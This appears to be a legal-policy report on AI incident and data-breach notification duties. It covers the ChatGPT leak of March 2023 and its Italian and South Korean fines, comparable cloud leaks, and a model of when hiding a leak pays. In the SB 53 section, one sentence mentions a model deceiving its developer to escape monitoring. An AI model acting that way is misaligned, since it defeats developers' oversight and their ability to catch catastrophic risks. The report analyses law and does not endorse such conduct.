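The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. High-risk systems include those used for recruitment, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients, as well as AI in some medical devices. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It can also be an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights".

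Those last words could cover a cross-user leak, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU and the GDPR requires adequate security. But if the clinics in the example use software that only transcribes and files patient notes, the software is not high-risk and this duty does not apply to the leak.

By contrast, if a fault in a hospital's triage system showed one patient's record to another hospital because the provider had neglected the system's security, the infringement would be reportable on a literal reading. If a doctor treated the wrong patient because of the stray record and seriously harmed them, the incident would also be reportable because of the harm to health.

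The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The reporting duty is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it has little to apply to until the rules that classify systems as high-risk take effect.

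Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most powerful models, have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, adds deadlines of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach related to the model and 15 days for an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations.

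The invented leak probably does not trigger this duty, even if the provider's model is powerful enough to be covered, but the point is debatable. A user could argue that the service infringed the GDPR and that the model was indirectly involved because it wrote the leaked replies. The provider could reply, more persuasively, that the model answered every prompt correctly and a cache sent the answers to the wrong people, so the same fault could have occurred in a webmail service. The user's wider reading would also make almost any GDPR infringement by a chatbot company a serious AI incident. A leak that arose in the model's own calculation, for instance between prompts in the same batch, would be harder to exclude.

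### California's SB 53

SB 53, California's law on the most powerful AI models, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of these models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours.

The definition covers unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers set in training) or loss of control of a model, if either causes "death or bodily injury". It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, caused in one of several specified ways, such as by helping someone make biological weapons.

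SB 53 clearly doesn't cover the invented leak, because it exposed users' text, not the model's weights, and nobody lost control of the model. The number of victims wouldn't change that. SB 53 wouldn't cover a fault that showed a million Californians' chats to strangers, even if every chat contained a diagnosis and the provider had to report the breach under the state's breach-notification law.

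## How regulators judged the ChatGPT leak of March 2023

Regulators in Italy and South Korea fined OpenAI under data protection law for failing to properly report the cross-user ChatGPT leak of March 2023. Neither penalised the company for the fault itself. The Court of Rome has since annulled the Italian fine without deciding whether OpenAI broke the reporting rules.

### What leaked

OpenAI reported that, besides the chat titles, the first message of a new conversation may have appeared in another user's history if both users were active at around the same time. It later found that the same fault may have exposed the payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March. Another subscriber could have seen an affected person's name, email address, payment address, card type, card expiry date and the last four digits of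 the card number, but not the full number.

The 1.2% figure includes everyone whose details a stranger could have seen. OpenAI believed the number whose details actually reached someone else was "extremely low". It also thought a few confirmation emails might have gone to the wrong people before 20 March, but had not confirmed any.

OpenAI did not say how many users had chat titles or first messages exposed, although a title can reveal an illness or a divorce. The regulators' figures, 440 people in Italy and 687 in South Korea, apparently include only Plus subscribers whose account and payment details were at risk. They would exclude a free user whose chat titles appeared in a stranger's sidebar.

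The Italian regulator also describes the fault a little differently from OpenAI. Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) describes the system duplicating pairs of prompts and replies and sending them to other users' queues. Taken literally, this would mean that strangers received whole replies, which OpenAI never reported. It is more likely a loose description of the leftover data in the Redis connections, since the decision elsewhere attributes the leak to a bug in an open-source library.

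### Who heard about it, and when

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 20 March 2023, 01:00 Pacific time | The period in which payment details may have leaked begins. |
| 20 March, 07:50 | A user reports a fault to OpenAI. |
| 20 March, 10:00 | The period ends. |
| 23 March | OpenAI notifies the Irish data protection authority. |
| 24 March | OpenAI emails the people potentially affected, publishes a blog post and creates its Irish subsidiary. |
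| 28 March | The EDPB adopts its final guidance on companies with no EU establishment. |
| 30 March | The Italian authority orders OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data for the time being. |
| 26 July 2023 | South Korea's regulator fines OpenAI. |
| 15 February 2024 | The Irish authority recognises OpenAI's subsidiary as an EU establishment. |
| 2 November 2024 | The Italian authority fines OpenAI. |
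| 18 March 2026 | The Court of Rome annuls the Italian decision. |

OpenAI told the Irish authority how many people in the EU were potentially affected and how many lived in each country. The Irish authority asked for more information on 13 April, and OpenAI replied on 27 April.

OpenAI said that its emails to users were voluntary, because it didn't consider the risk to them high. When Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened its case in January 2024, it argued that the emails amounted to an admission of high risk. This argument is weak, because a company can warn people about a moderate risk, and treating the warning as an admission would give other companies a reason to keep quiet.

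The Garante did not use the argument in its final finding, which records that OpenAI had assessed the risk as low. But even a low-risk breach must be reported to the authority, because Article 33 of the GDPR exempts only breaches that are unlikely to result in any risk. OpenAI would have struggled to rely on that exemption after reporting the breach to Ireland.

### Why telling Ireland was not enough

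Under the GDPR, each national authority normally supervises what happens in its own country. For cross-border cases, the one-stop-shop lets a company deal mainly with one authority instead of many. The authority in the country of the company's main or only EU establishment leads on these cases and works with the other authorities concerned. A chatbot company with its main establishment in Dublin can report a leak once, to the Irish authority, even if it affects users in twenty countries.

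In March 2023, OpenAI ran ChatGPT from California and had no establishment in the EU. It told the Garante that it had been about to open an Irish subsidiary when the leak happened, and had assumed in good faith that the Irish authority would share the report with the other authorities. OpenAI said it created the subsidiary on 24 March, a day after it sent the report.

The Garante rejected this defence. An establishment has to be a real and lasting operation, so a company that existed only on paper would not have qualified, and OpenAI had not created even a paper company by the day of the leak. The one-stop-shop therefore didn't apply. Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces 15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025) reports the Garante's finding that OpenAI had to tell the authority of every country whose residents the leak had affected. That included telling the Garante about the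 440 affected Italian users, but the Garante had learned of the leak from the press.

OpenAI's good faith is a better argument for a small fine than for no fine. It sent a full report to a European regulator on time and had no obvious reason to hide the leak from the others. But the report already gave the number of Italians affected, so OpenAI could have sent the same document to the Italian regulator that day with very little extra work.

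### €320,000 out of €15 million

The leak led the Garante to investigate ChatGPT, and most of what the investigation found had nothing to do with the leak. The Garante divided its fine as follows:

| Infringement | Fine |
| --- | --- |
| No documented legal basis for training on personal data, poor information for the public, and no age checks | €9,000,000 |
| Failure to run a public information campaign as the Garante had ordered | €5,680,000 |
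| Failure to notify the Garante of the leak | €320,000 |

The missing notice accounted for about 2% of the total. The Garante rated this infringement as low in seriousness because few Italians were potentially affected, the data were ordinary and the cause was a bug in an open-source library. It also gave OpenAI credit for taking the service offline, fixing the fault quickly and reporting the leak, though to the wrong authority.

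The Garante was probably thinking only of the payment details when it used the word "ordinary". The word fairly describes a name and the last four digits of a card number, but not every chat title.

The final order lists Article 32, the GDPR's duty to keep data secure, among the infringed articles and omits Article 33. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the Garante had never accused OpenAI under Article 32 and its reasoning finds a breach of Article 33. The decision is not a ruling that OpenAI's security was inadequate.

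### Guidance that came eight days late

The EDPB adopted its final guidance on this point on 28 March 2023, eight days after the leak and five days after OpenAI's report to Ireland. Ropes & Gray's *Bad news about GDPR breach reporting* quotes the new paragraph 73, under which appointing a representative in the EU doesn't bring a company into the one-stop-shop, so the company still has to notify every authority concerned.

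Before then, a company based outside the EU would typically notify only the authority in the country where its representative was, according to RPC's *European Data Protection Board updates guidance on data breach notifications*. The law firm Orrick thought the older guidance left room for interpretation on whether this was enough.

But OpenAI had some warning. The EDPB had published a draft with the stricter rule in October 2022, open for comment until 29 November. Orrick's *42 the Answer to the Number of Authorities Notified in Cross-Border Breaches* (2022) told companies about it that month and said the new wording eliminated any doubt. The Garante cited an older underlying rule, from guidelines issued in 2016 and revised in 2017, that a company with no EU establishment has to deal with the authority in each member state where it is active.

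The old practice would also have helped OpenAI only if it had a representative in Ireland. In the published part of its defence, OpenAI relied on the planned subsidiary and didn't mention a representative, though the Garante redacted five other points. The late guidance might have justified a smaller fine, but it doesn't show that reporting only to Ireland was lawful.

### The Court of Rome's judgment

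OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds, one of which concerned the duty to notify. In March 2025, the Court of Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full €15 million. The court annulled the whole decision a year later (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) on the first ground, that the Garante was no longer the competent authority.

The court accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened its case in January 2024. On 15 February 2024, the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's subsidiary as the company's establishment in the EU. From then on the one-stop-shop applied, and the court held that the Garante should have transferred the case to Ireland immediately. Instead, the Garante kept most of the case and issued its decision almost nine months later.

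The court relied largely on a 2019 EDPB opinion about companies that move or create their main establishment while an authority is investigating them. According to the opinion, the case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already made a final decision. The court acknowledged that the opinion is not a primary source of EU law but treated it as authoritative guidance on the GDPR.

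The Garante had argued that only continuing infringements transfer to Ireland. In its view, the failure to notify was complete when the 72 hours ran out on 23 March 2023, so Italy could still punish it. *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025) explains that the Garante did send Ireland the complaint about ChatGPT's inaccurate statements, because it considered that infringement ongoing.

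The court found no legal basis for this distinction. The EDPB wrote in its opinion that the problem arises "mainly" with continuing infringements, and the court took "mainly" to mean that it can arise with finished ones too. The court added that the Garante's approach would create uncertainty, since lawyers often disagree about whether an infringement has ended. An authority would also have to study the infringement in detail before knowing whether it had the power to do so. The court noted that other national authorities had sent their OpenAI files to Ireland.

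Because this settled the case, the court did not examine the other nine grounds, so it did not decide whether OpenAI should have notified the Garante in March 2023. If anything, the judgment supports the Garante on that point. The Garante could lawfully open a case in January 2024 only because no lead authority had yet taken over, and the same was true when the leak happened. A company's move to Ireland can change which authority may later fine it without changing which authority it must notify.

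### Can Ireland punish the missing notice?

In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm says that the alleged infringements remain open and that the Irish authority will "presumably" deal with them.

*Establish, Then Escape?*, a summary of an article on the European Law Blog, casts doubt on whether the Irish authority can punish OpenAI for failing to notify the Garante. A lead authority gets its power from the company's establishment in its country, and OpenAI had no Irish establishment at the time of the failure. The court may therefore have taken the case away from Italy without giving it to another authority. The article gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company with no EU establishment that about a dozen European authorities are investigating. If DeepSeek opened an office in one member state and had it recognised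 a month before the first fine, all the other authorities would have to give up their cases, and the new lead authority might be unable to punish earlier conduct.

This is a serious objection. The EDPB's opinion provides for the file's transfer, but an opinion can't give a regulator a power that the GDPR doesn't. However, the court's rule is easy to apply, because everyone can check the date on which an authority recognised an establishment. It also prevents several authorities from issuing conflicting decisions about the same conduct.

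The failure to notify may also have been a continuing infringement. Article 33 still requires a report after the 72 hours have passed, with reasons for the delay, so the infringement arguably continued after 23 March 2023 for as long as OpenAI had not told the Garante. The case would then have belonged in Ireland even under the Garante's own distinction. The Court of Justice could settle both points if a national court referred them.

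The annulment may not be final. Cross-Border Data Forum (2026) reported in March that the Garante couldn't yet assess whether to appeal because it had not received the court's full reasoning. On its website, the Garante describes the decision as "temporarily removed", which suggests it may hope to restore the decision but doesn't prove it has appealed. ADVANT Nctm wrote in June that the Italian case had closed "for now", and still expected an Irish decision.

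GALA's *Enel vs Garante case* describes how Italy's Court of Cassation overturned the annulment of another Garante fine, of more than €26 million against the energy company Enel. The Court of Rome had annulled the fine because it thought the Garante had missed a 120-day deadline. The Enel case concerned a different rule, so it is weak evidence of who would win an appeal over OpenAI.

### South Korea's decision

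South Korea's case was simpler because the country has no one-stop-shop, and its regulator finished it four months after the leak. According to Asia Business Daily's *User Personal Information Leak*, the Personal Information Protection Commission began to investigate after OpenAI's public notice and press reports. The commission found that the leak had exposed details of 687 Korean ChatGPT Plus users, and traced it to a previously unknown bug in open-source caching software.

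At the time, OpenAI had to report a leak to the Korean authorities within 24 hours. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Personal Information Protection Commission ruling in an investigation into OpenAI compliance* records that the Commission fined it 3.6 million won, about $2,800, for missing that deadline. The Commission also recommended improvements, but it did not find that OpenAI had been lax in protecting the data.

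The 24-hour deadline was very short for a leak that took days to understand. The first user reported the fault at 23:50 on 20 March, Seoul time. If the 24 hours started then, they ended just before midnight on 21 March, and OpenAI would have been late even if it had sent the Korean regulator a copy of its Irish report on 23 March. OpenAI could have argued for a later start because it discovered the exposure of payment details only "upon deeper investigation", but it would still have needed to report within a day of that discovery.

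OpenAI might not have to report the same leak to the Commission today, because its 687 victims fall below South Korea's current threshold of 1,000 people for leaks of ordinary data. It might have to report the leak if the Commission also counted people whose chat titles had leaked, because there might be more than 1,000 of them and some titles could reveal sensitive data.

### What the two cases leave undecided

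Both regulators treated the leak as reportable even though a software bug caused it and nobody had attacked OpenAI. That part of the Italian decision no longer has legal force, but OpenAI had accepted that the leak was reportable when it reported it to Ireland. A provider would therefore find it hard to argue that such an accident falls entirely outside the notification rules.

The cases are much less helpful for judging leaks of conversation text. If the ChatGPT leak had exposed only chat titles, the regulators would have had to decide whether a title without a name is personal data and how much harm its exposure could do. They did not have to decide either question because the leak also exposed payment details with names and email addresses, as in an ordinary leak from an online shop.

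Neither regulator separated confirmed misdeliveries from possible exposures. The Garante called the 440 Italians "potentially" affected in one passage and affected in another, and its reasoning on the duty to notify didn't depend on how many of them had data that reached a stranger. OpenAI had confirmed that some confirmation emails went to the wrong people. Neither decision covers what a provider should do if it can't confirm any misdelivery.

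The decisions also give little help in determining when the 72 hours start. The Garante accepted that a report on 23 March was in time but did not say whether OpenAI became aware when the user wrote at 07:50 on 20 March or later that day, once engineers had confirmed the fault. It didn't have to decide, because it objected to where OpenAI sent the report, not when.

Both cases concerned OpenAI as the controller of its own consumer app. Neither regulator considered what a provider must tell a business customer whose API text has leaked, or when that customer's own deadline begins.

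The hypothetical provider can report the leak from its chat app to the Irish authority alone, but only if its Irish subsidiary is a real operation and its main establishment in the EU. If the subsidiary is only a registered name with no staff, the provider is in the same position as OpenAI in March 2023 and should notify every authority concerned.

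## What comparable cloud and web leaks show

The ChatGPT decisions cover a single leak. Older web and cloud services provide more cases, because a faulty cache or login system can show one person's home videos or bank account to another, just as it can with chats.

In six of the eight incidents below, a fault showed users each other's data during ordinary use. The other two, Microsoft's ChaosDB flaw and Facebook's token flaw, exposed data only if someone exploited them. The table includes them because Microsoft warned customers even though there was no sign of misuse, and because a regulator fined Facebook's owner for an incomplete breach notice.

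| Incident | How long the fault was live | Possible exposure | Confirmed exposure | First notice to customers | Regulator's decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloudflare, 2017 | Nearly 5 months | About 1.24 million page requests | Data of about 150 customers | 5 days after it learned of the fault | None known |
| Facebook, 2018 | 14 months | Up to 90 million accounts at first | About 29 million accounts | 3 days after it found the attack | €251 million in fines |
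| Google Takeout, 2019 | 5 days | No separate figure | Some users' videos | About 10 weeks after the fault ended | None known |
| GitHub, 2021 | Under 2 weeks in total | Under 0.001% of sessions | A very small number of accounts | 6 days after the first complaint | None known |
| Klarna, 2021 | 31 minutes | 9,500 app users | No separate figure | Same day | Shortcomings, but no penalty |
| Microsoft ChaosDB, 2021 | Several months | Thousands of customers | No misuse found | 2 weeks after the researchers' report | None known |
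| Wyze, 2024 | Part of one day | No separate figure | About 13,000 recipients | Within 3 days | None known |
| Asana, 2025 | About a month | About 1,000 customers | None published | 12 days after it found the bug | None known |

A regulator may still have asked questions or closed a file without publishing anything.

### From broken web pages to an AI connector

Cloudflare carries traffic for millions of websites and can alter their pages on the way, for example to hide email addresses from spammers. Cloudflare (2017) reported that when a page ended with a broken HTML tag, one of its programs could read past the end of the page into neighbouring memory, which held other customers' requests, and add what it found to the page. A visitor to a small shop's website could receive part of a stranger's request to an unrelated site, including a login cookie.

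GitHub, which stores software projects, had a fault that leaked logins rather than text. GitHub's *How we found and fixed a rare race condition in our session handling* (2021) traces the fault to a memory object that the server reused for every request. A background task read one user's login cookie from the object and wrote it back after the object had passed to another user's request. The second user received the page they had requested along with the first user's cookie, which logged them in as the first user.

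Klarna, a Swedish bank and payments company, released an update on 27 May 2021 that signed app users in to other people's accounts, where they could see names, postal addresses, purchases and payment methods. PortSwigger's *Fintech firm rules out external attack* adds that some users reported seeing a different stranger's details each time they logged in.

After an outage in February 2024, Wyze's home security cameras all came back online at once and overloaded a newly installed caching library. Malwarebytes quotes Wyze's explanation that the library mixed up device and user identifiers, so customers received still images from other people's homes. The ChatGPT leak also came from a library that handled cached data, and it also worsened under unusual conditions.

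Google Takeout, a tool for downloading copies of one's own data, put some people's videos into strangers' downloads between 21 and 25 November 2019. Google never explained the fault in much detail. 9to5Google's *Some Google Photos videos in ‘Takeout’ backups were sent to strangers last November* reports that Google called it a "technical issue" and that photos did not leak.

In 2025 Asana, which makes project-management software, offered a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools and data. A bug in the server could give its users data from other organisations, though only within each user's permissions, according to UpGuard (2025). TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* lists discussions and uploaded files among the material that could have leaked. The bug resembles the missing search filter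 that can put one law firm's lease in another firm's answer.

ChaosDB was a flaw in Cosmos DB, Microsoft's hosted database service. In August 2021, researchers at the security company Wiz found that one of the service's features let a customer obtain the keys to other customers' databases. Anyone with a key could read, change or delete the data.

### Counting what strangers saw

Wyze (2024) told customers that about 13,000 users had received images from other people's cameras, and that 1,504 of them had tapped on one. Most taps only enlarged the image, but a few opened a video.

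A thumbnail reveals part of a room before anyone taps it, so the smaller number doesn't show how many people saw something private. Under the GDPR, the disclosure would happen at delivery in any case. Both numbers count recipients, but a breach notice has to give the number of people whose homes appeared in the images. Wyze included those people only in a combined figure, a little under 0.25% of its users.

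First estimates were often badly wrong. Wyze initially identified 14 cases but later raised its count, while Klarna cut its estimate from 90,000 users to 9,500, according to Verdict. Cloudflare first reported 770 web addresses with leaked data in search engine caches, and six days later it had removed more than 80,000 cached pages.

Cloudflare had to estimate much of the extent of its leak because it had kept few records. Cloudflare's *Quantifying the Impact of "Cloudbleed"* (2017) explains that the company stored details of only 1% of requests and had deleted those from before 8 February 2017. The fault had been live since September 2016. Engineers checked hourly traffic totals and records of program crashes for signs of an attack in the earlier months, and found none.

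Cloudflare also estimated each customer's risk. Busier websites were more likely to have data in memory when a leak occurred, so it published the number of leaks to expect at different levels of traffic. More than 99% of its customers had fewer than 10 million requests a month. Cloudflare expected less than one leak for each of them and concluded that their data probably hadn't leaked.

That is true of most of them, but a leak is still possible when the expected number is below one. The table applies Cloudflare's rate to three sizes of customer and treats leaks as independent.

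| Requests a month | Leaks to expect over the whole period | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 0.011 | 1.1% |
| 1 million | 0.11 | 11% |
| 10 million | 1.1 | 67% |

A million customers in the top row would have about 11,000 expected leaks in total, though each could reasonably say that its own data was probably safe. The clinic with 150 possible exposures is in a similar position. Cloudflare could name only the roughly 150 customers whose leaked data it had found in search engine caches.

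Cloudflare also examined a sample of thousands of leaked pages. On average, a leak held about 68 of Cloudflare's internal headers and 0.44 cookies. The sample contained no passwords, card numbers or health records, though Cloudflare warned that this didn't prove none had leaked.

The warning was justified, because even if a random sample of 3,000 pages contains no passwords, the true share could still be as high as about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. Across 1.24 million leaks, that would be more than 1,200 passwords. A particular customer can't use such a sample to judge whether to worry, even if it shows that leaked passwords are rare.

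### Whom the companies warned

Most of the companies didn't limit their warnings to confirmed victims, though they chose very different ways to reach everyone else.

GitHub contacted the accounts it knew the fault had affected. It then logged out every user and explained why in a public notice. GitHub (2021) estimated there that the fault had misrouted fewer than 0.001% of sessions. Its engineers had searched the logs for misrouted sessions, but they couldn't use the logs to find a cookie that a stranger had received but not yet used. Logging everyone out invalidated any such cookie.

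Microsoft emailed more than 30% of Cosmos DB customers and told them to replace their keys, although it had found no sign that anyone except researchers at Wiz had used the flaw. Wiz thought Microsoft should have warned more customers, because the flaw had been exploitable for months and Microsoft had emailed only those whose keys were vulnerable during Wiz's research.

Under the GDPR, ChaosDB probably resembles the EDPB's web-hosting example, in which a flaw that nobody has exploited may not be a notifiable breach. Microsoft still had a good reason to notify its customers, because only they could judge how much harm a stolen key would do them, and replacing the key would protect them even if a theft did not appear in the logs.

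Asana told customers that the bug "could have potentially exposed certain information" to other users of the MCP server. It also sent them a contact form that, according to Mashable's *Asana bug in AI feature may have exposed data to other users* (2025), was meant to help establish which companies' data might have leaked. Wyze wrote to all its users, including those the fault had not affected.

Google seems to have written to the people it could identify. In an email quoted in Sophos' *Someone else may have your videos, Google tells users*, it told recipients that one or more videos in their account "was affected". This notice is more useful than a general warning, but it requires records that link each video in a download to its owner. Cloudflare could do the same only for the roughly 150 customers whose data it found, and everyone else had to rely on its public estimates.

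These cases don't prove that the law required the warnings. An image of somebody's living room isn't on California's list of data types, for example, so Wyze probably had no duty under state law to tell most of its Californian customers. The table also omits companies that kept quiet about similar leaks, so it may make disclosure look more common than it is.

### Five days, twelve days, ten weeks

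Cloudflare had the best reason to delay telling the public. It stopped most of the leak within 47 minutes of receiving the details from a Google researcher and finished the repair in under seven hours. But search engines had stored copies of the leaked pages, and an announcement would have sent people looking for them, so Cloudflare spent five days getting the copies removed before announcing the leak.

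A provider could make the same argument while it deletes misdelivered replies from strangers' chat histories. But the argument applies only to public announcements. It doesn't justify withholding a confidential report from a regulator, or leaving a business customer uninformed if that customer could help contain the leak.

The timing of Google's notices is harder to explain. Engadget's *Google Photos bug sent private videos to strangers* (2020) reported the notices on 4 February, 71 days after the fault ended. A stranger could have downloaded a video long before its owner heard about the leak. Whether Google missed a GDPR deadline depends on when it discovered the fault and how much risk the exposed videos posed, and neither is public.

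Asana found its bug on 4 June 2025 and took the server offline. It notified customers on 16 June, according to Mashable. Many of those customers would have been controllers of the data in their projects, with Asana as their processor. If Asana knew on 4 June that there had been a breach, a contract with a 48-hour limit like Anthropic's would have required notice by 6 June. Asana could reply that it knew only of a possible exposure, but a customer whose team had put staff complaints or sales contracts in its projects would probably have wanted to know about that too.

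GitHub had good evidence of its leak earlier than most. Two users reported the fault within hours of each other on 2 March 2021, and the logs confirmed that their sessions had appeared at two internet addresses. If the GDPR applied, GitHub could hardly have claimed to be unaware of a breach for long after that, so a report to an authority would have been due several days before it cancelled all sessions on 8 March. GitHub didn't say in its posts whether it sent one.

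### Short leaks and tiny percentages

Companies often describe a leak as a percentage, which can make a large one sound negligible. At its worst, Cloudflare's fault affected about one request in 3.3 million, yet it caused more than 630,000 leaks in under a week. GitHub's figure of 0.001% of sessions would mean 1,000 people's sessions out of 100 million. A breach notice needs to state how many people were affected and what kind of data leaked, and a percentage does little to establish either.

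Klarna was investigated over a fault that lasted only 31 minutes and involved no attack. In July 2021, Sweden's financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, announced that an existing inquiry into the bank's security would also cover whether it had broken its duty of confidentiality (*FI investigates IT incident at Klarna*, 2021). The GDPR doesn't require an attack for an incident to count as a breach either, although a security executive quoted by PortSwigger called Klarna's "more of a leak than a breach" because there hadn't been one.

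The regulator closed the case in March 2022. Finansinspektionen's decision, *Undersökning av informations- och cybersäkerhet* (2022), found shortcomings in how Klarna managed system changes and met its duty of confidentiality. The regulator took no further action because of the nature and extent of the shortcomings, because Klarna had corrected most of them and planned further improvements, and because those that remained were minor. Swedish banking law allows the regulator to decide not to intervene on such grounds.

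Klarna's quick repair may therefore have helped it avoid a penalty, but the regulator still found against the bank. The case is a limited guide to breach notification because the regulator applied banking law and did not consider whether Klarna had reported to a data protection authority on time.

### The Facebook token decision

The Facebook decision deals directly with breach notices. Facebook's "View As" feature showed users how their profile looked to another person. A video uploader introduced in July 2017 could, when used with "View As", produce a login token for that other person's account. From 14 to 28 September 2018, attackers used such tokens to get into about 29 million accounts, including about 3 million in the European Economic Area.

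Facebook cancelled the tokens of about 50 million accounts that it first thought the attack had affected and, as a precaution, those of another 40 million that people had looked up with "View As". Three years later, GitHub similarly logged out all its users.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced its decisions against Meta, Facebook's owner, in December 2024. It divided the fines as follows:

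| Infringement | Fine |
| --- | --- |
| The breach notice left out information that Meta could and should have included | €8 million |
| The records did not properly document the breach and the steps taken to fix it | €3 million |
| The system's design did not build in data protection | €130 million |
| The default settings did not limit the use of personal data to what was necessary | €110 million |

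The first two fines were for how Meta reported and recorded the breach, and the regulator could have imposed them even if Meta's security had been faultless. They made up about 4% of the total. The same regulator had earlier fined Twitter only for late notice and poor records.

Phased reporting doesn't cover information that a controller could have provided at the start. The hypothetical provider would have the same problem as Meta if it reported its 12 confirmed misdeliveries but left out the 1,900 possible exposures it already knew about.

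The regulator based the two large fines on Article 25, which covers design and default settings, rather than Article 32, the general duty of security. An AI provider could face a similar case if it designed a shared cache that did not check who owned each entry. But attackers had taken data from millions of Facebook accounts, so the fines are a poor guide to what an accidental leak of a few chats would cost.

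Only one of the other seven incidents in the table led to a known decision by a regulator, and it imposed no penalty. The Cloudflare leak happened before the GDPR applied, and ordinary data leaked in the United States may fall outside every notification law. The lack of published decisions is therefore weak evidence that regulators approved of the companies' conduct.

### Where conversations differ

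Klarna could describe its leak in one sentence because its app showed the same kinds of information about everyone. The 12 misdelivered texts in the invented example range from a diagnosis to a recipe request, so the people concerned would learn almost nothing if all the texts were described as "conversation data".

Cloudflare's sampling method also works less well on chats, because a program can't reliably count confessions, business plans or remarks that could end a marriage. Even an accurate count would only describe the leak as a whole, but the duty to warn people depends on what leaked about each of them.

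The leaked Google videos and Wyze camera images are better comparisons for this problem. Footage may show an empty garage or a child in the bath, and neither company could have known which without looking. Wyze dealt with this uncertainty by notifying everyone.

Wyze customers' complaints were easier to believe than reports of a leak in an AI service, because a camera doesn't make up images of a stranger's living room. A few screenshots were enough to justify an urgent search of the logs. An AI provider may first need hours to rule out the possibility that its model made up the data.

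Some of the remedies don't carry over either. GitHub could cancel a misrouted cookie and Microsoft's customers could replace their database keys, which ended most of the danger even if nobody knew who had received the cookie or keys. An AI provider that has misrouted logins should cancel them too, since each one may open years of conversations, but it can't revoke a diagnosis or other text that strangers have already read.

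AI providers have one advantage over Cloudflare, whose customers had no list of the requests that were in memory when it leaked. Chat-app users can usually open their history and see what they wrote. The hypothetical provider could write to the users whose chats may have been exposed and send each a link to their conversations from Monday between 09:00 and 15:00. Users could then judge whether it would matter if a stranger had read them, without anyone at the provider reading the chats first. The provider could send the two clinics a list of request identifiers and times, and the clinics could look up the patients in their own records.

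## Whether notification rules improve AI security

Legislators wanted breach-notification laws to prevent leaks as well as make companies disclose them. Most research on whether the laws prevent leaks concerns identity theft and ordinary companies in the United States, and it finds a small improvement or none. The laws probably work less well for AI services, because a provider can leak a conversation without the victim, or even the provider, ever finding out.

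### Why disclosure might help

If a cache fault shows Ann's diagnosis to a stranger, Ann suffers the harm, while the provider keeps whatever it saved by not testing the cache properly. A duty to report makes the provider bear some of the consequences. It has to write to Ann and answer a regulator's questions, and it may lose customers, so it has more reason to test the next cache.

*Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (2026) combined data on identity theft with a public list of breaches to estimate what victims paid out of their own pockets. Its upper estimate for the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax was $1.72 billion, more than twice the company's settlement. The same method would miss most of the harm from a leaked chat, because someone whose manager has read their resignation letter has no fraudulent charges to count.

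Notification also lets victims protect themselves and helps regulators spot patterns. If three providers report mix-ups in the same open-source caching library, a regulator can warn everyone else who uses it. *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Asghari and colleagues, 2023) identifies six goals behind the GDPR's duty to notify, so the duty could be worth having even if it does little for security.

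### When hiding a leak pays

Suppose a provider knows about a leak that nobody else has noticed. Let q be the chance that somebody discovers it anyway, S the sanction and lost trust that would follow, and R the cost of reporting it now. If the provider cares only about money, it gains by hiding the leak when

q × S < R

In the ChatGPT case, the Italian regulator set the fine for failure to notify at €320,000. If reporting a small leak costs €100,000 in legal fees and staff time, and a fine of that size is the only sanction, hiding the leak has a lower expected cost than reporting it whenever the chance of discovery is below 31% (100,000 ÷ 320,000).

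The chance of discovery may well be that low. The victim of a cross-user leak sees nothing, and the recipient may think the model made the text up. If each recipient has a 5% chance of making a complaint that exposes the leak, a single misdelivery stays hidden 95% of the time. With 12 misdeliveries, the chance of discovery rises to 46%, and the provider would do better to report. If each recipient's chance is only 1%, the chance of discovery with 12 misdeliveries is 11%, and the provider would do better to hide those too.

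The fines came to about €727 per affected user in Italy and about $4 in South Korea (The Korea Times, *ChatGPT fined $2,829 for exposing personal info of 687 Korean users*, 2024). The South Korean fine of $2,829 is less than the assumed cost of reporting, so it wouldn't give a purely self-interested company a reason to report even if discovery were certain.

Neither fine is a good guide to the penalty for concealing a leak, because OpenAI had announced this one publicly and a court has since annulled the Italian fine. Lewis Silkin puts the whole €15 million at about 1.58% of OpenAI's worldwide turnover for 2023, which makes the €320,000 about 0.03%. An authority could impose a much larger fine for a deliberate cover-up, since the GDPR allows up to €10 million or 2% of turnover for failing to notify.

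Lost trust may cost the provider more than either fine. Suppose it earns €200 million a year from business customers and would lose 1% of that, or €2 million, if somebody exposed a hidden leak. An honest report might also drive some customers away. The table shows how much the result depends on these assumptions.

| Assumption | Cost of reporting (R) | Cost if discovered (S) | Hiding pays if q is below |
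| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the Italian fine | €100,000 | €320,000 | 31% |
| A fine of €10 million | €100,000 | €10 million | 1% |
| Italian fine, and exposure loses €2 million of business | €100,000 | €2.32 million | 4% |
| The same, but an honest report loses €1 million of business | €1.1 million | €2.32 million | 47% |

The last two rows differ only in how customers treat a provider that discloses the leak. If customers punish disclosure half as much as a cover-up, the provider again has an incentive to hide the leak.

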